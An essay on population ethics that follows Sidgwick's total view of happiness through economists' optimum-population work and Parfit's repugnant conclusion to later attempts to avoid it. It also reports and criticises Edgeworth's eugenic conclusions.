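Five years after the *Methods* first appeared, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth turned Sidgwick's question into a mathematical problem in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). He sought the distribution of goods, the distribution of labour, and the "quality" and number of the population that together would produce the greatest possible happiness. He defined happiness as the number of people enjoying it, multiplied by how long and how intensely they enjoy it, summed over everyone. This is Sidgwick's product with time as an explicit factor, and Edgeworth credited the *Methods* with the exact definition of utilitarianism.

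Edgeworth assumed, with Malthus, that as population grows the goods available to it grow more and more slowly, so population should have a limit, though not necessarily the one Malthusians would choose. To find it, he asked how well off the worst-off class would be at the best population size. In his simplest case, everyone lives on a fixed stock of goods, and anyone who emigrates leaves their share to the others. The last person who should stay is the one whose happiness just equals the happiness the others would get from that share. Since the others would get some happiness from it, that person's happiness must be above zero.

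The result changes if people also produce goods. A labourer who adds more to the stock of goods than he takes from it benefits everyone else. If his own life is at −1 but his work gives the others 3 units, the total is 2 units higher with him. Edgeworth concluded that the happiness of the worst-off class could be positive, zero or negative, depending on whether its members produce less than they consume, the same amount, or more. Average happiness alone does not show whether such a class is below zero. He thought that a society with a class below zero could not last in practice, both because misery causes political instability and because only people with some comfort limit their families.

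Edgeworth's treatment of the "quality" of the population is much uglier. He assumed that the capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, is inherited, and differs between classes and probably between the sexes. He concluded that people above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and people below it should have none. He required the highest scientific certainty before anyone sacrificed the present to the future, but he also warned against applying Bentham's principle, that everyone counts for one, until someone could measure happiness scientifically. The eugenic conclusion comes from his assumptions about heredity and class, which the product rule does not require.

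Economists later searched for an "optimum population", by which many meant the size with the highest output per head. In 1996, Broome wrote that economists very commonly adopted the average view and that few had defended it explicitly. Sidgwick had made a similar complaint about the school of Malthus.

In *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality* (2012), the economist A. B. Atkinson starts from Sidgwick's sentence about weighing gains against losses and works out Edgeworth's simplest case for a world where everyone is alike. If a fixed amount of consumption is shared equally, an extra person gains the happiness of an average life but takes one person's share of consumption from the others. The population is too large when the happiness the others lose is greater than the happiness the extra person gains.

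Atkinson sets zero happiness at consumption of $1.25 a day, then the international line for extreme poverty, and assumes that happiness rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness. Total happiness is then greatest when everyone consumes about 2.7 times the zero level, or $3.40 a day. Average world consumption was more than seven times that, so on these assumptions the population was far below its best size. But the result depends heavily on the zero level. Raising it to $2.50 doubles the best level of consumption to $6.80 and halves the best population. The result also depends on how happiness rises with consumption, and Atkinson shows that one can make the best population as small as one likes by choosing a suitable relationship between the two.

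James Meade, in *Trade and Welfare* (1955), preferred total to average welfare and took into account that new people work as well as consume. The cost of an extra person is what that person consumes minus what he or she adds to production. Edgeworth had made the same comparison for his worst-off class. Partha Dasgupta named this the Sidgwick-Meade Rule. In Atkinson's example, if a newcomer produces half of what he consumes, the best level of consumption drops from $3.40 a day to about $2.06. Atkinson points out that the rule still omits the schools and roads that new people need, the damage they do to the climate and the inventions they may make.

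In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2024) used a measure of total welfare to reassess economic growth since 1960. They found that, on average across countries, a 1 per cent increase in population was worth nearly as much as a 3 per cent increase in consumption per person. A measure of growth per head gives no weight to the extra people.

Dasgupta no longer accepts Sidgwick's rule as it stands. In *Birth and Death* (2016), he argues that Sidgwick misinterpreted the hedonistic zero, and that this may be why philosophers have objected to the large populations Sidgwick's theory seems to favour. He proposes that each generation may give its own well-being more weight than that of people who don't yet exist, which leads to a smaller population and a higher standard of living. In the invented country, 3 million people deciding whether to become 4 million would weigh their own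 loss of 3 million units against the newcomers' discounted gain of 6 million. If they counted the newcomers' happiness less than half as much as their own, they would stay at 3 million.

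## Testing the answer: from Sidgwick to the repugnant conclusion

In the invented country, growth should stop at 4 million people because beyond that point average happiness falls faster than the population rises. The product rule doesn't guarantee such a point. Suppose instead that average happiness is always 10 divided by the square root of the number of people.

| Population | Average happiness | Total happiness |
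|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Here a 1 per cent rise in population lowers average happiness by about half of 1 per cent, so the total always rises and no population size is best. A million people would have 0.01 units each and 10,000 units together. On the total view, every increase in population is an improvement, even though it brings everybody closer to the zero level.

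In a real country, the average could not keep falling this slowly, since land and food would run out and people's happiness would drop below zero. In Atkinson's example, people in the best population still consumed well above the zero level. Sidgwick was thinking about actual populations, so he had little reason to ask what his rule implies about populations of any size.

### McTaggart's oyster and Broad's objection

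The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart reached a similar result about the length of a single life. It appears in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence*, which C. D. Broad edited and which came out in 1927, after McTaggart's death (Broad 1927, *Editor's Preface*). McTaggart held that any value of finite intensity and duration "may be surpassed by a value of much less intensity" if the weaker one lasts long enough (quoted in Broad 1938, *Examination of McTaggart's Philosophy*).

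McTaggart applied this to a million years of brilliant human life and an "oyster-like life" with only slightly more good than bad. If the human life contains 100 units of happiness a year, it totals 100 million. An oyster with a thousandth of a unit a year would overtake it after 100 billion years. McTaggart admitted that many people would prefer the human life to an oyster's life of any length, but he thought they were mistaken. He said we can easily picture the difference in quality but not the difference between one enormous length of time and another, and that we care too little about the very distant future.

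McTaggart was comparing single lives, not populations, but he had already argued in *The Individualism of Value* (1908) that the value in the universe is only an aggregate of the separate values of conscious beings. He wrote that we can call one town more drunken than another, although a town can't get drunk, and that we then mean either the aggregate or the average drunkenness of its inhabitants. If we add value across beings as he added it across years, 100 billion oysters that each live for one year are as good as one oyster that lives for 100 billion years.

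Three years after editing McTaggart's book, Broad (1930), in *Five types of ethical theory*, objected to utilitarianism because it adds up happiness across people. If utilitarianism were true, he argued, we would have a duty to increase a community's numbers whenever this raised total happiness "in the least", even if it lowered the average. He thought that such action, "so far from being a duty, would quite certainly be wrong".

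Broad gave no argument for this verdict, which he found "perfectly plain". It applies to Sidgwick's mild cases as well as extreme ones. Broad would condemn a policy that turned 100 people at 10 units into 150 at 8, and not everyone will share his certainty. He was also judging an action, so one could agree that a government wrongs its citizens by making them worse off for the sake of newcomers and still think that the larger population contains more good.

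### Parfit's repugnant conclusion

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked about outcomes instead of duties, and chose a much more extreme case. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguished choices that affect only who will exist from choices that also affect how many people will exist. He stated what he called the repugnant conclusion about the second kind of choice. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, we can imagine a far larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

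Suppose the ten billion people have 100 units of happiness each, or one trillion in total. Two trillion people with 1 unit each have two trillion units, so by the product rule they are the better population. Lowering each person's happiness to 0.01 units would not avoid this result, because 200 trillion people at that level would also have two trillion units.

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004, a reprint of an earlier paper) describes what these lives might be like. The people never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". Parfit concedes that the world's resources could never support so many people, but he argues that we can still use a "merely technically impossible" case to test a principle. He contrasts it with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who would get more happiness out of any resource than we would lose by giving it up. Parfit thinks the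 monster is a poor test because nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than ours, whereas we can imagine a drab life and then suppose that very many people live that way.

Setting resources aside changes Sidgwick's question. He asked how far a population should grow, so the answer depended on how quickly growth would lower average happiness. Parfit compares two complete populations, whether or not either could turn into the other.

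### The mere addition argument

A critic of utilitarianism could accept all this and give up the total view. Parfit's mere addition argument doesn't depend on the total view, so it makes that response much harder to defend.

| | People and happiness | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| B | 20 at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

A+ contains the ten people of A and ten more who are less happy but have good lives. The groups live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed, so neither affects the other. Even if the extra people don't make the world better, it is hard to believe that they make it worse, since their lives are worth living and their existence harms no one.

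In moving from A+ to B, the better-off ten lose 20 units each, or 200 in total, while the worse-off ten gain 30 each, or 300 in total. Because both outcomes contain twenty people, B is better on both the total and average views. Anyone who cares about equality will agree. But if A+ is no worse than A, and B improves on A+, then B can't be worse than A either. Yet Parfit thinks most of us believe that it would be worse to have twice as many people who are all worse off.

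We can then repeat the process. Adding twenty people at 40 to the twenty at 80, and then bringing everyone to 64, gives us forty people at 64. After 21 rounds there are about 21 million people with slightly less than 1 unit each. To conclude that this population is better than the original ten, we also have to assume that we can rank any two populations against each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out. Someone who thinks that some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor as good as each other can reject this conclusion.

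Parfit also considers the objection that inequality makes A+ worse than A. He asks us to imagine that the worse-off people are deaf, and worse off only for that reason, and asks whether it would have been better if they had never existed. Another objection is that the newcomers are bad for the original ten, who drop from 100 to 80 in B. Parfit replies that we can take A+ as the actual world from the start, then ask whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never lived and whether a change to B would be an improvement. To deny that B is better than A+, we would have to say that a loss to the best-off matters more than a larger gain to the worst-off.

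Sidgwick would have had no difficulty with any of this, since the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500 to 1,600. He distinguished total from average happiness, and his rule implies the repugnant conclusion if populations can be as large as we like. The Stanford entry describes him as "close to acknowledging the implication", which seems fair. But he never compared excellent lives with lives near zero, and the only "absurdity" he saw in his rule was its false precision. He also had nothing like the mere addition argument, which troubles people who have never accepted the total view. The modern debate about total and average happiness goes back to him, but it was Parfit who formulated the paradox.

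### Sidgwick on the end of mankind

Parfit also cites Sidgwick for support near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, where he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the war with survivors. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater, because the survivors could rebuild and civilization could last for a very long time. He says classical utilitarians would agree, and credits Sidgwick with the claim that the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime.

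He seems to have in mind a passage on celibacy in Book IV, chapter 5 of the *Methods*, where Sidgwick discusses whether someone may do what would be disastrous if everyone did it. Sidgwick says that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, but that an individual may still choose celibacy because there is no danger that too few others will have children. He adds that judging the universal refusal a crime depends on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals, who would presumably outlive us.

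Parfit therefore reports Sidgwick's view correctly in substance, though he leaves out this condition and changes the example. Sidgwick's example of universal celibacy illustrates the total view better in one way, because celibacy kills nobody, whereas a war that kills everyone is also terrible for its victims. Universal celibacy would be hard on the last generation, who would grow old with no one to look after them, but that alone could hardly make it the greatest of crimes. Most of the harm has to be the lost happiness of people who would never exist. Narveson would not count that as a harm, and on the average view it is no loss if those people would have been only as happy as everyone before them.

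### Changing Sidgwick's sum

Many philosophers have looked for a rule that ranks ten billion people at 100 above two trillion at 1 without the faults of the average view. Most of their proposals in effect change how Sidgwick adds up happiness.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life before adding. If the critical level is 5, *n* people with average happiness *a* have a value of *n* × (*a* − 5). The ten billion are worth 950 billion, and the two trillion are worth minus 8 trillion. But a life at 3 counts as −2, although it is good for the person who lives it. Adding ten people at 3 lowers the value of the world by 20, while adding one miserable person at −10 lowers it by only 15, so it is better to add the miserable person. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion, and the average view also implies it.

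Moving the critical level doesn't solve the problem. At a level of 5, lives at 6 count for 1 each, so a trillion people at 6 are better than the ten billion at 100. If that still seems repugnant, we can raise the level, but then more good lives count against an outcome. Gregory Kavka treated lives between zero and the critical level as neutral, but his view still gives us no reason to welcome a life at 3.

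On variable-value views, each additional person counts for less as the population grows. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng formulated a version that multiplies average happiness by a number that rises more and more slowly as people are added. If the first billion people count in full and each further billion counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, any population, however large, counts as fewer than 10 billion people. The ten billion people at 100 are then worth about 651 billion, while the two trillion at 1 are worth no more than 10 billion.

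This rule also leads to the sadistic conclusion. If we add ten billion people at 1 to the ten billion at 100, the value drops from 651 to 444 billion, because the average falls by nearly half. If we instead add one billion people at −1, it drops only to 623 billion. We also have to decide how to count misery. If miserable lives count for less and less too, then the trillionth person in torment hardly matters. If they count in full, we can turn a good world into a bad one just by enlarging it. A million very happy people and one miserable person seem good on the whole, but if we keep multiplying both numbers, the misery grows without limit while the value of the happiness does not.

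### The average view in a large world

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) shows that whether the average view avoids the repugnant conclusion depends on who else exists. Suppose that a million people live at the zero level whatever we do, and that we can add either ten people at 100 or 2,000 people at 1. Average happiness is 1,000 / 1,000,010, or about 0.001, if we add the ten, and 2,000 / 1,002,000, or about 0.002, if we add the 2,000. The average view therefore favours adding the 2,000 people, whose lives are barely worth living.

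This follows from the earlier formula for adding *m* people at *b* to *n* people at *a*, which changes the average by *m* × (*b* − *a*) / (*n* + *m*). When *n* is very large, *n* + *m* is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on *m* × (*b* − *a*). This is a critical-level view with the level set at *a*, the average of the people we can't affect. If *a* is zero, this becomes the total view.

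If the million people were at 10 instead, the 2,000 newcomers would lower the average and the ten would raise it, so the average view would favour the ten. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the unaffected population is large, since it includes past people and animals, and perhaps beings on other planets. We don't know their average happiness, so anyone who follows Sidgwick in counting every sentient being can't assume that it is high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

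### Goods that no amount of others can match

Sidgwick assumed that all pleasures and pains lie on a single scale. If some goods are better than any amount of others, that assumption is false, and we can't find the best population by multiplying the number of people by their average happiness. Broad suggested something close to this about McTaggart's oyster. A human life can have a pattern in time, like an opera, while the oyster's is like one note on a tin whistle. Broad doubted that any extra length could make up for that.

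Kraut (2017) defends this reply in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, comparing the oyster to a student who writes many C papers but is still a worse student than one who writes a few A papers. He says we need no explanation of why no amount of mild pleasure could add up to more than a human life, because our experience of the two kinds of good makes the judgement self-evident. Parfit explored the same idea for populations. As we move from excellent lives towards muzak and potatoes, people might lose first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, and no number of drab lives would make up for these losses.

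Superior goods are difficult to defend because good things can get worse by very small steps. Imagine a series of days that runs from a superb one to one of muzak and potatoes, each only slightly worse than the one before, perhaps by a single pinprick. If enough days of each kind could outweigh any number of the kind before, then enough days of muzak and potatoes could outweigh any number of superb ones. A defender of superior goods must therefore say that, somewhere in the series, some number of days of one kind is better than any number of days that are only a pinprick worse. Arrhenius proved this result, which is awkward for Kraut because we do not seem to find any such break in experience.

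### Avoiding both conclusions

In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, the economist Norihito Sakamoto (2022) gives a rule that avoids both by adding two quantities together. The first rises with total happiness but never passes a fixed limit, so size alone can't make a population best. The second is the geometric mean, a kind of average that is high when everyone is very happy and drops to zero if even one person is at or below the zero level.

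Sakamoto illustrates the drawback of that last feature with a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people. One additional person at the zero level could ruin most of its value, however happy everyone else became. He also gives a rule without this defect, but it gives misery absolute priority, so one person slightly below zero makes the world worse no matter how much happier everyone else becomes. He calls both results unacceptable.

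He also proves that a cleverer formula can't avoid these problems. Suppose that adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones, and that value never jumps when happiness changes by a tiny amount. Then adding one person with happiness just above zero is at least as good as adding a million just below zero, and adding a million just above zero is at least as good as adding one just below. As both levels approach zero, these comparisons imply that adding one person at zero is exactly as good as adding a million at zero.

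Suppose we start with ten people at 100, and raising them to 200 would make up for adding one person at zero. It would then also make up for adding two million people at zero. If sharing the same total equally is never worse, we can then divide the 2,000 units among everyone, leaving about two million people with about 0.001 units each. This outcome is at least as good as the original one, and the same holds however many people we add. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, we have to give up one of these plausible assumptions.

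### Accepting the conclusion

The remaining reply keeps Sidgwick's sum and accepts the repugnant conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), argues that some instances of the conclusion don't seem repugnant, so the conclusion as such is not repugnant. But this reply implies that, given the choice, we would have to prefer two trillion drab lives to ten billion excellent ones, which most people who consider the case find very hard to believe.

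In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö, Ng and Broome, published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement in *Utilitas* about how much weight that reaction deserves. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They add that the conflict among plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory matter and may be decisive. They neither endorse nor oppose the total view, and take no joint position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

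The signatories agree for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition because we can't grasp very large numbers and are bad at seeing how small amounts add up. We may also imagine ourselves in the populations and prefer the one where we would be happier, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others point out that no real choice may ever involve such populations, so theories that rank them differently could still have the same implications for every decision we face.

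The doubts about large numbers help Sidgwick against Parfit's case more than against Broad's. We can easily grasp 100 people at happiness level 10 and 150 at level 8, and someone who thinks the larger population is worse isn't confused by its size. But it is much less clear that most people think it is worse.

Parfit came to trust the intuition less. In a paper published in 2017, the year he died, he called part of his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we can't justifiably reject strong arguments merely by saying that their conclusions are implausible. Zuber and colleagues quote this remark with approval, though they acknowledge that he might never have agreed with their three points.
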